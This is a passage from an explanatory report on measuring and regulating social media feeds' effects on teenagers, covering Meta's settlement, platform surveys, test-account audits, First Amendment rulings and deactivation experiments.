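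The auditor would also need a comparison group, but would not have one if Meta introduced the block for every teenager at once. Meta could easily create one by staggering the launch, giving teenagers in some randomly chosen areas the block a few weeks earlier. The agreement's deadlines might limit how long Meta could delay the block elsewhere.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters can point out that Meta has to change its products now, before scientists agree on how much harm those products do. A two-hour limit that teenagers cannot turn off is much stronger than the voluntary tools Meta offered before. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, fewer than 2% of users had adopted some of Meta's safety tools, and fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the auditor would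 check whether the protections were "actually effective".

The auditor may also be the states' clearest advantage over New Mexico. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) describes it as an example of the "compliance teeth" that New Mexico could not get through its court order. This is a good argument for settling, because a company can agree to supervision that a judge might hesitate to impose.

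Critics say the agreement leaves the most important part of the product unchanged: the formula that selects what appears in the feed. Two hours is enough time for 360 clips of 20 seconds each, and Meta can still choose them to maximise engagement. Its main duty concerning the feed is to remind teenagers four times a year that they can switch to the chronological version. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that the same option in the EU has produced no measurable evidence of greater satisfaction or well-being. This is a reason to doubt that the option helps, but EU law never required companies to survey the people who switched, so little evidence is to be expected either way.

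The sharpest criticism has come from people who worked on the abatement plan. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who co-wrote it, said in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that the deal could be a "Trojan horse" for self-regulation. He saw no real disclosure of harm and no duty of care, and worried that the rules would keep out new platforms that did not depend on engagement. Lawrence had read the text for only an hour. He was too pessimistic about data, since the auditor can examine Meta's raw records, but he was right that the public will learn little from them.

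Secrecy is a serious weakness if the audits are meant to build knowledge. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements but noted that the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential. If the auditor found that the night-time block did not improve sleep, the attorneys general could press Meta to do better, but a parent, a researcher or a judge in another case might never find out. The tobacco settlement was more useful in this respect because it released documents that helped researchers for decades.

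Florida's attorney general called the settlement sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The full $17.1 billion is about one month of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate, and Meta will pay it over several years. Still, measuring the agreement's effects would take far less. Massachusetts alone expects at least $366 million, and 1% of that would provide more than $3.6 million for surveys that follow teenagers' sleep and mood across several apps. The states can spend their money on a range of programmes, including some for young people's mental health, so a group of them might be able to fund the outside half of the abatement plan without asking Meta for anything.

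### Cases after the settlement

A larger judgment followed in October, in a separate New Mexico case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech on Facebook. A jury found that Meta had misled users 43,899,720 times. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. This single-state penalty is larger than the multistate settlement, but it punishes past statements and does not measure users' well-being.

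The August settlement also left thousands of claims by families and school districts pending. In May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) listed the next federal trial in a school district's case, Tucson's, for January 2027. If the district wins, the judge could order the holdout and surveys that the states did not obtain. The companies could also settle before the trial, as they did in Kentucky, in which case the district would have to negotiate for the holdout and surveys.

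## Independent measurement: surveys, test accounts and safety ratings

Researchers can ask teenagers about their experiences online without a court order, so some reformers want outsiders to track harms using surveys, test accounts and whatever company data they can get. They argue that a company has a conflict of interest when it studies its own product. If it finds harm, it may have to give up a profitable feature, and plaintiffs may use the finding against it. The company also decides what its researchers study, which results to publish and when to stop. Even if its employees do careful work, the public may get a misleading picture.

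### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta began Project Mercury, a study of what happens to people who stop using Facebook. School districts suing the company described it in a court filing that became public in November 2025. According to the filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, which it internally attributed to negative press coverage of the company. The filing also cites employees who thought the findings were valid, one of whom compared Meta's silence about them to the conduct of tobacco companies.

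Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on selected quotations. The flaw could be real, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better without it may report that they do. Published experiments of this kind have the same weakness, but other researchers can read them and debate how much it matters. The public did not learn about Project Mercury for five years.

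Critics can also cite research selectively. After former Meta employee Frances Haugen leaked company research in 2021, a headline reported that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta's head of research objected that the headline could equally have stressed the positive or neutral effects. In *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad'*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) say Meta had a point, because the same chart showed that 37% of teenagers said Instagram made them feel better about themselves.

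### How 0.08% and 11% can both be right

Companies usually publish how much content broke their rules, but parents would rather know how many children had a bad experience. To measure rule-breaking, a company takes a random sample of views (occasions on which someone saw a post), has trained reviewers compare each post with its written policy, and reports the share that broke it. Lubin and colleagues cite a report in which Facebook put this share at 0.08% for bullying and harassment. Yet in surveys, 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past seven days.

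These are percentages of different things, and a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. On the invented video app, someone who watches 20-second clips for 40 minutes a day sees 840 a week. If 0.08% of views broke the bullying rule, and every user had the same chance of seeing such a clip, about 49% of users would see at least one in a week (1 − 0.9992^840 ≈ 0.49). Most of them would be onlookers rather than victims, so this does not explain the 11%.

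The definitions differ as well. If a girl's classmates post photographs of a party they deliberately didn't invite her to, she may well feel bullied, but a reviewer would find no broken rule. A sample of posts might never include a cruel private message. The 0.08% also covers users of every age. The 11% comes from Instagram's own survey, so the two figures may refer to different apps.

Lubin and colleagues accept that surveys are harder to collect and more subjective, and that measures of content probably respond more to a particular intervention. An engineer testing a new bullying filter would therefore want to know the share of views that contain bullying. That share is a poor guide for a regulator concerned with well-being, because a company could lower it by removing more of the worst posts without changing teenagers' experiences.

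### What Instagram's users told Meta

Meta had better information than it published. It regularly surveyed a random sample of Instagram users about their bad experiences, but the results became public only in 2023, when the whistleblower Arturo Béjar drew attention to them. Lubin and colleagues give the figures for the youngest users.

| Experience on Instagram in the past seven days | Users aged 13 to 15 |
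|---|---|
| Saw content that made them feel worse about themselves | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexually explicit content | 19% |
| Received an unwanted sexual advance | 13% |
| Were bullied | 11% |
| Saw content that encouraged or depicted self-harm | 8% |
| Were offered drugs | 4% |

So many teenagers use Instagram that even the smaller percentages represent many people. In a separate leaked study, more than 70% of Facebook users reported seeing content they wanted to see less of, often within five minutes of starting to scroll.

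Much of this content breaks no rule. Technology companies have acknowledged that "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a rule, often get more engagement, so a feed that ranks by engagement shows them more often. Surveys can pick up these posts, which a count of violations would miss.

The figures would be much more useful with a comparison. Eleven per cent is alarming if the figure on other apps is two per cent, and less so if the figure at school is higher. Meta surveyed Instagram's users only about Instagram, so it could not make these comparisons.

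### Surveys that compare platforms

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California (USC) has filled part of this gap by asking the general public questions that companies once used internally, and on which platform each experience happened. According to Lubin and colleagues, its surveys showed that users of X often saw harmful content, and that Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, produced a disproportionate number of negative experiences. Nextdoor employees who wanted changes could cite those results to their managers.

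In November 2026 Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jeff Hancock, who studies communication at Stanford, announced that they were building a larger, permanent national survey of the harms teenagers experience on each platform. Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, explain that it builds on Meta's internal survey. The Neely Center is a partner.

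The group had already published a first survey in the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that it covered 20 platforms, including email and text messaging, and 472 teenagers aged 13 to 17. *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a version with 482 teenagers, gives more detail, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. The teenagers belonged to a panel that researchers had recruited at random, so the results, unlike those of a volunteer poll, can represent the country. Between February and December 2025, the teenagers reported what had happened to them online and in person in the previous four weeks.

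Platforms differed most in their effects on sleep. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the app for disrupting their sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users, 11.3% of people who sent text messages and 0.6% of those who used email. Snapchat had the most unwanted contact and sexual advances. Instagram tended to have more violent images, more unwanted sexual images and more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves. Girls were almost twice as likely as boys to report the last of these (29.1% versus 15.5%).

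Surveys that also ask about offline life can show which harms are more common online. Teenagers were much more likely to come across unwanted sexual images online than offline (13.5% against 2.0%), and the same was true of violent images (10.5% against 1.6%). *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) found that bullying was about as common in person as online, and that more teenagers reported it in person than on any single platform. A regulator who saw only Instagram's bullying figure (11%) could easily have concluded that bullying was mainly an online problem.

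Pew Research Center's *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026), based on a survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents, also found that TikTok's users stood out for saying that the app hurt their sleep. This agreement matters because outsiders have interests of their own. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the *JAMA Pediatrics* paper, testified as an expert witness in the recent Meta trial and helped write the abatement plan, and Haidt campaigns to keep under-16s off social media. But anyone who suspects that they slanted the questions can repeat the survey.

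### Small samples and the problem of cause

With 472 respondents, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, before any allowance for weighting. If a second survey of the same size found 13%, the increase could easily be due to chance. To measure a change to within one point, researchers would need about 7,000 teenagers in each survey, and about five times as many for an app that only one teenager in five uses. A permanent survey will therefore have to be far bigger than the first one to show whether a platform is getting safer.

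A larger sample would not solve the problem of cause, which affects some harms more than others. If a stranger sends a fifteen-year-old a sexual image on Snapchat, no one needs an experiment to know where it happened, and receiving the image is itself the harm. Surveys are therefore well suited to acute harm. (They still can't show whether Snapchat's design made the message more likely.)

Reports of lost sleep are harder to interpret, because a teenager who blames TikTok is making a causal judgement and can't know whether they would otherwise have been asleep or watching television. People who already sleep badly may also be more likely to choose TikTok. Each teenager answered questions about every platform they used, which helps a little because researchers can compare the same person's reports about TikTok and YouTube. This removes differences between users, but it doesn't rule out the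 possibility that the same person opens TikTok on bad nights and YouTube on good ones.

Depression is harder still, since few people could say which app, if any, had contributed to it. A difference in depression rates between TikTok's users and YouTube's would justify a randomised study, which would still be needed to test whether the apps caused the difference.

### Test accounts

Surveys also cannot show exactly what a feed recommended. To find that out, researchers can open accounts for fictional users, have each account watch or like certain things, and record what the feed recommends next. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, so a company may close the accounts or threaten the researchers.

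Test accounts can show what causes an algorithm to recommend certain clips. Researchers could use them for the audit suggested earlier, with some accounts posing as fifteen-year-olds who watch dieting clips and others as fifteen-year-olds who watch cookery clips. If the accounts were otherwise identical and the first group then got far more dieting clips, the early viewing would have to be the cause. But because software runs the accounts, the experiment cannot show whether a girl who watches the same clips would skip meals or lose sleep.

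Hilbert and colleagues combined 151 such audits from 33 studies of YouTube, Google Search, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and other services. They counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was potentially harmful, whether through misinformation, extremism, discrimination, or danger to children or mental health. On average, 8 to 10% of recommendations were bad, with little difference between platforms or kinds of risk. In the 62 audits that also recorded good recommendations, about a quarter of all recommendations steered people away from harm. Accounts could fall into spirals of bad recommendations, but spirals of good ones were more likely.

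These percentages probably overstate what an ordinary user sees. Auditors look where they expect problems, and many program an account to find them. Their definition is also broad, which helps explain why the result is about a hundred times the share of views that Facebook reported for bullying.

Hilbert and colleagues compare the rate of harmful recommendations with the contamination American regulators tolerate in food. By their rough estimate, the FDA's defect levels allow flaws such as mould or insects in about 7% of samples, and the Department of Agriculture accepts *Salmonella* in up to 7.5% of samples of chicken and ground beef. Officials monitor contaminated chicken but keep no similar count of harmful recommendations, and the comparison makes a fair case that they should.

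The comparison with food does not show that feeds are about as dangerous. The FDA's defect levels apply only to harmless defects, and cooking kills *Salmonella*, while viewers have no equivalent step before watching a clip. The paper's own figures also show that a contamination rate is a poor guide to harm. *Listeria*, another bacterium, turns up in 7 to 12% of food samples, about as often as *Salmonella*. Yet *Salmonella* makes about 0.4% of Americans ill each year, 400 times the figure for *Listeria*, which is about 0.001%. Epidemiologists know this because they count patients as well as bacteria. Hilbert and colleagues say they have not measured the severity of harm or shown what causes it.

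Outsiders can reach firmer conclusions when they test whether a safety feature works as the company promised. Duffy (2026) reported on one such assessment in June, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*. In the October 2026 Children and Screens podcast *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson discusses her research with Béjar and others on why these features fail, and explains why some changes Meta accepted in its August settlement may not reduce harm. If a company promises that its filter blocks self-harm posts but a test account for a thirteen-year-old receives them, no one has to establish what causes depression before asking the company to fix the filter.

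### Company data, on the model of clinical trials

Most of the records that would link what people see to how they feel are on company servers, and companies have been poor at sharing them voluntarily. Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024), in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, describe two failed attempts to study Facebook. In 2018 researchers at Harvard announced a partnership with the company called Social Science One. Facebook delivered only a fraction of the data it had promised, and its changes to protect privacy made some of that useless for research. Funders and academics eventually withdrew. In 2020 researchers at New York University tried to collect data without Facebook's help, using a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw. Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts, citing privacy.

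Drug companies once made the same objections about privacy and trade secrets. For decades they kept most of their trial data private, until a series of scandals led Congress to intervene. The FDA must now publish the documents behind its approvals, and companies must post trial results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers who need individual patients' records can apply to more restricted programmes, such as the Yale Open Data Access Project.

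Morten and colleagues take three lessons from this history. First, the benefits of opening secret data are hard to predict, so a law should not grant access only for questions that officials have already thought of. Second, a legal right to data achieves little unless an institution puts it into practice, as the FDA and the National Institutes of Health do by organising the data, paying for research and enforcing the rules. Third, different data need different safeguards. For the video app, this could mean publishing weekly totals of how many teenagers saw long runs of dieting clips and letting only approved researchers study individual viewing histories.

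The article makes a good case that privacy and commercial secrecy are manageable problems. But drug companies have to measure patients' health to win approval, while platforms' experiments mostly record engagement. If Congress copied only the rules on sharing data, researchers might receive thousands of well-run experiments on viewing time and very few on sleep.

Researchers could add the missing information by asking survey respondents for permission to see their viewing records. They could then check whether teenagers who reported poor sleep were watching after midnight and what they watched. These records would be better evidence than memory alone. But poor sleepers have more waking hours to watch, so the records would still not show whether the poor sleep or the late watching came first.

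### The comparison with cars

Haidt and colleagues prefer a comparison with car safety to one with food or drugs. In the 1950s, buyers who wanted seat belts usually could not get them, partly because manufacturers feared that belts would make cars look dangerous. The government blamed crashes on drivers. Then researchers began to collect collision data systematically and found that car design caused some injuries. A rigid steering column, for example, could be pushed into the driver's chest. This evidence, along with public campaigns and congressional hearings, helped bring about a 1968 law that required seat belts in new cars. Later, safety ratings let buyers compare models, and manufacturers began to compete on safety.

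A rating system would give parents a reason to prefer one app to another, and could give a company credit for an improvement for which it currently sees only a drop in viewing time. It would not require a regulator to approve each change to a feed or decide what a feed is for. However, teenagers choose apps mainly because their friends use them, so a platform may lose fewer customers over a bad rating than a carmaker would.

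The planned survey has no equivalent of the crash tests on which car safety ratings heavily depend, in which engineers send different models into the same barrier with the same dummies. Asking teenagers about their bad experiences is closer to collecting accident reports. Safety researchers also divide deaths by miles driven, because a popular car will be in more crashes than a rare one. A fair rating for apps would similarly have to account for how much people use them, and perhaps for their benefits. Otherwise an app could look safe just because teenagers use it for only ten minutes a week.

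Haidt and Hancock have debated the effects of social media for years. Haidt believes it is one of the two main causes of the decline in teenagers' mental health. He relies partly on company research that came out in lawsuits. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites one such finding, from Meta, that most clinicians believed social media worsened anxiety and depression in adolescents, though the clinicians may be wrong. Hancock thinks social media harms some teenagers but is only one of many causes of the decline, and that it can also do them good.

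Both still need to know which harms are common, on which platforms and among which teenagers. Haidt wants data on how large the danger is, while Hancock thinks the data would help identify the teenagers and products that need attention. Their collaboration also makes the results harder to dismiss, since neither could easily choose questions that favoured his own side.

The survey alone won't settle Haidt and Hancock's dispute about what causes depression, but it could provide evidence for one side. Suppose TikTok redesigned its app and reports of lost sleep among its teenage users fell by half. If those users' depression scores hardly moved over the next two years, that would be evidence against Haidt's view. A sharp fall in their scores, with no fall among teenagers who had never used TikTok, would be evidence against Hancock's.

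## The case against treating algorithms like food or drugs

Opponents of the comparison include technology trade groups, civil libertarians, and psychologists who doubt that social media has much worsened teenagers' health. Some reject any government role in how a feed works. Others mainly object to letting an agency block new feeds, and would welcome more data.

### Ranking as a form of speech

Technology companies argue that they express an opinion when they rank posts, as an editor does when picking stories for a front page. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the editor's choice from the government. Drugs are different because a pharmacist who hands over a tablet isn't expressing an opinion.

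The Supreme Court largely accepted this in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove, label or demote users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds, not everything the laws might cover. But the majority wrote that Facebook and YouTube exercise editorial control when they apply their own content rules to their main feeds, and that Texas could not override that control to improve the balance of opinion online.

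If choosing which posts to show is speech, requiring an agency to approve a new ranking formula before release is like requiring a censor to approve a newspaper before it is printed. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and hardly ever allow one.

A duty to measure and report is less drastic, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. Two California laws have run into that limit. The first made large social media companies tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment, and how many posts they had acted against. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that requiring these reports was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take a position on contentious questions,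 such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. California called the law a transparency measure, but the judges replied that even a transparency measure must pass strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. Under that test, which few laws pass, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

The second law, California's design code for children's online safety, is closer to the European model. It required companies to write assessments of the risks their services posed to children and to reduce those risks. The same court blocked that duty in 2024. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief against parts of the code, the judges found that the duty "falls well short" of strict scrutiny. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifted the injunction on much of the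 rest of the code, but the assessment duty was not part of that appeal and "remains enjoined".

Supporters of measurement can answer that survey results are facts, so reporting them doesn't require a company to express an opinion, as defining hate speech does. The video app could report how many teenagers had high depression scores without taking a position on any post. Courts apply a lenient test to compelled commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". But that test may not cover a report to a regulator, which is not an advertisement, and a company would certainly argue that its own depression figures are controversial. Neither California case concerned a duty to survey users and report the results, so a legislature that imposed one would be taking a legal risk.

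### Feeds that only follow the user

The justices in *Moody* also declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm that responds "solely to how users act online", as *TikTok After Moody* explains. Zhao, the Harvard law student who wrote it, proposes asking whether the algorithm takes account of the videos themselves. If it uses only records of who watched, liked or shared each video, and aims only at engagement, nobody at the company is conveying a view about what people should see. Illinois says that TikTok's feed works this way. At least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to end their lawsuits early, some of them on this ground. Judges assume at that stage that the state's account of the facts is true, so TikTok can still contest it.

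The legal scholar Jack Balkin objects that engineers chose to maximise engagement, so the feed still serves human purposes. Zhao thinks this argument would protect too much, because a company could claim protection for any ordering by saying its message was "relevance". Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier raise a more practical objection. They believe that hardly any algorithms of this pure kind exist. The software that spaces out troubling videos on TikTok's European feed supports their view, since it needs some information about each video's theme. If the American feed has a similar rule, Illinois's description will be hard to defend. This is awkward for regulators, because a company may strengthen its claim to constitutional protection by adding a safety rule to its ranking formula.

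Civil liberties groups disagree about how far *Moody* reaches. EFF, a digital rights organisation, reads it as protecting personalised feeds that follow a company's own content standards, "whether by algorithm or otherwise". EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* stresses that most of the justices would let a state regulate even those feeds for a valid reason. Texas failed because its reason was to change the mix of opinions in the feeds. Courts have long accepted protecting children's health as a compelling reason, although the state must still choose a suitable means.

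### The Ohio ruling

An Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the law by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Judge Eric Clay agreed that selecting content for a feed is protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, but concluded that the law survived it.

Clay had to address a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show a direct causal link to harm. He thought Ohio's evidence was better. It included findings by the US Surgeon General and research that identified "a potentially significant connection" between social media and depression, though Clay conceded that much of the evidence showed only correlation. He also said the cases differed because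 Ohio was addressing the effects of using social media, not the ideas children might find there.

Only Clay took this view of the evidence. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding the free-speech question, and Judge Kevin Ritz would have struck the law down. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, argues that Clay accepted a correlation when the Supreme Court had required proof of causation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026), accuses the court of cherry-picking its evidence.

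The judges declined to reconsider in August (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026), but later that month they left the block on enforcement in place for now (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*, 2026). By late October NetChoice, which had brought the case, was preparing to take it to the Supreme Court (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

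Other recent rulings have favoured the states. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld California's law on addictive feeds, as Johnson (2026) notes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce, while lawsuits continue, a law requiring parental permission for most app downloads, according to Totenberg and Martin (2026) in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*.

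None of these laws requires a company to assess its effect on well-being, but the dispute over evidence could affect a law that did. If Calvert's standard applied to a duty to run experiments, a state would need proof that feeds cause harm before it could order the tests most likely to provide that proof.

### An unproven premise

Sceptics say that feeds have produced nothing comparable to the deaths that led Congress to tighten drug regulation. Their best authority is *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a research review by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the US government. The committee concluded that existing research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Most studies could not separate cause from correlation, and the committee found possible benefits, such as friendship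 and support, as well as possible harms.

Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, argues that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation between use and poor well-being even if the apps did no harm. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, an association about as weak as the one for regularly eating potatoes.

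Critics of the National Academies' conclusion say it does not address the question regulators need to ask. Jonathan Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch distinguish whether social media caused the national decline in teenagers' mental health from whether the product is safe for children. A toy can be dangerous without changing a country's injury rate. If a feed made one teenager in twenty worse off by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest, average well-being would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

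In a January 2026 review, the French agency ANSES, whose main work includes assessing food safety, reported that social media harms adolescents in several ways, including lost sleep and poorer body image, and that girls are more affected. It did not regard social media as the only cause of adolescents' worsening mental health. This conclusion is more worrying than the American finding but compatible with it, since social media can harm adolescents without explaining a national trend.

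The disagreement is partly about who should have to prove what when harm is uncertain. Drug law requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe. Sceptics think this is the wrong rule for communication, since nobody asks a publisher to prove that a novel is harmless, and a platform might never be able to prove that its feed harms no one. This is a good argument against requiring approval but a poor one against measurement, because uncertainty about an effect is a reason to measure it. The National Academies' committee itself called for standards on platform design and transparency and for better access to company data.

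### One molecule and many feeds

A feed lacks a drug's fixed dose and agreed purpose, and its effects depend on what the content means to each viewer. A joke that cheers up one viewer may humiliate another. Much of the content also comes from other users, so a feed could do more harm this year than last because people had become crueller, even if the software stayed the same.

The variety of services makes the problem worse. Ohio wrote its law with addictive feeds in mind, but the companies in that case included Goodreads, where teenagers discuss books, and Dreamwidth, a blogging site that does not rank posts by predicted interest. Officials would learn little about either from a single test of "social media". Even on one app, a person may follow the news, keep in touch with a cousin and look for a job, and a change that helps with one of these may hinder another.

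The use of randomised trials in psychotherapy partly answers this objection. No two sessions are alike, much depends on what the therapist says, and researchers cannot identify a single active ingredient, but they can still compare people who were offered the therapy with people who were not. An A/B test allows the same kind of comparison for a feed. Food is an even closer parallel, because a diet is a mixture that differs from person to person and serves pleasure and company as well as nutrition.

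Psychotherapy is easier to evaluate than a feed in one respect, because patient and therapist generally agree that the aim is to relieve an illness, whereas people using a feed have no common aim. Researchers could record several outcomes but would have no agreed way to combine them. Results would also go out of date as the content changed. This is a strong objection to permanent approval but a much weaker one to repeated measurement, which would detect the change.

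### Who decides what counts as well-being

Suppose a feed shows people more news about a war, and they become more anxious, but many would still rather know. A regulator who counted the added anxiety as harm would be putting people's mood ahead of their own judgement about what is worth knowing. Libertarians consider this paternalism, and their objection is especially strong when the users are adults, who may reasonably prefer an entertaining evening to a good night's sleep.

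The industry group NetChoice argues that parents should decide how their children use the internet, and that laws like Ohio's take this power from them. It also warns that the sensitive records collected to comply with such laws will attract criminals. A database of teenagers' depression scores would be at least as likely to attract them.

Political misuse is the more worrying possibility. Lubin and Gilbert count reduced belief in institutions as a structural harm, but an accurate report of police corruption rightly reduces people's belief in the police. A government that controlled the measure could call that loss of trust a harm and pressure the platforms that carried the report. Civil libertarians made a related objection to the Kids Online Safety Act, fearing that officials would use claims about mental health to suppress material for gay and transgender teenagers. Even Clay, who sided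 with Ohio, wrote that his opinion did not endorse censoring information about American history or medical services.

The usual answer is that platforms already optimise people's behaviour for a goal that someone else chose. Engagement is no more neutral a goal than sleep, users never voted for it, and a teenager whose friends are all on one app can't easily reject it by leaving. This is true, but the risk of abuse remains because the state has powers that a company lacks.

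Narrow measures would reduce that risk. A question about lost sleep is much harder to turn against political opponents than a question about trust. Asking users whether they regret the time they spent would let them apply their own standards. Evaluators could publish their results without triggering an automatic limit, so parents would have better information and still make the decision. Officials who later set a limit would have to defend it separately.

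### The cost of measuring, and of knowing

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", argues that companies should generally be free to try new things unless someone can show that they will do serious harm. Waiting for permission delays large firms and may put small ones out of business. Europe's privacy law is a cautionary example. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the law led to the exit of about a third of the apps on Google's store, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

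Well-being surveys would be particularly hard for small companies because a small app needs nearly as many answers as a large one to get the same precision. In the hypothetical quarter, the evaluators contacted 1.2 million people to obtain 60,000 answers from each group. At the same response rate, an app with a million users could not get that many answers even if it surveyed all of them.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms. The California content-report law left out social media companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and Lubin and Gilbert would ask an app with a million users only for a plan. But teenagers can then move to an exempt app that nobody measures. Large firms also may not expect to benefit from regulation, since NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has spent years fighting these laws. Still, a company can oppose a rule and, once bound by it, want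 its competitors bound too, as Meta did after its settlement.

A more immediate problem is that companies have an incentive to avoid research. Zhao reports that in March 2026, a day after New Mexico's verdict against Meta, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a case about a young user's mental health. After such verdicts, a company lawyer has good reason to advise against studying depression, since even a reassuring result would do little to help the company.

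A drug maker faces the same danger but can't sell a new drug without running trials. Compulsory measurement would take away that choice for platforms too, though they might still do only what the law required and pick the least sensitive questions they could. Congress could also limit how lawyers use the results. Federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which lets the board look for causes without deciding who should pay. The same protection for platforms would encourage candour, but it would take evidence away from injured users, whose lawsuits have revealed much of what the public knows about company research.

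### Which proposals the objections hit

| Objection | Approval before release | Continuous measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking is speech | Hits hardest, because the agency could stop speech in advance | Hits compelled opinions about content, and leaves the position of compelled survey results uncertain |
| Harm is unproven | Hits hard if companies must prove safety | Mostly misses, though courts may demand evidence before they allow the duty |
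| A feed is not one product with one purpose | Hits hard, because an approval soon goes out of date | Hits the choice of outcomes, but not repeated comparison |
| Paternalism and political misuse | Hits, because officials must decide what benefit justifies release | Hits when officials choose the measures or attach limits to the results |
| Compliance costs protect large firms | Hits through delay as well as expense | Hits small firms, unless the law exempts them |
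| Liability discourages research | Mostly misses, because a company needs the evidence to launch | Hits voluntary measurement hardest |

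## Do platform algorithms change well-being? What the experiments found

Before a government makes platforms measure well-being, it needs some reason to think that their algorithms affect well-being. Surveys alone cannot provide one, since people may scroll more because they are already unhappy. Researchers have therefore run experiments that either pay people to stop using a platform or change what its feed shows them. A regulator of algorithms would learn more from the feed experiments, but the quitting experiments have had the largest samples and most of the publicity.

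### Paying people to quit

In 2018 a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Those who deactivated reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who kept their accounts active. The study, published in 2020, had well-being data for 1,637 people.

Some of the same economists then repeated the exercise with Meta's help and about twenty times as many people. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, describe two trials before the 2020 presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. All were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. (Meta began the unpublished Project Mercury in the same year, but in these trials outside academics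 had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.)

The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, and the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

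Quitting Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the people who had agreed to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The 0.060 and 0.041 figures account for this and estimate the effect of staying away completely.

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. If quitting Instagram had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 1.6% of the time. The researchers also tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and some would appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance.

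Both effects are small for an individual. Quitting Facebook would move a typical user from the middle of the distribution to just above 52% of people. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so quitting Facebook did about 22% as much good and quitting Instagram about 15%.

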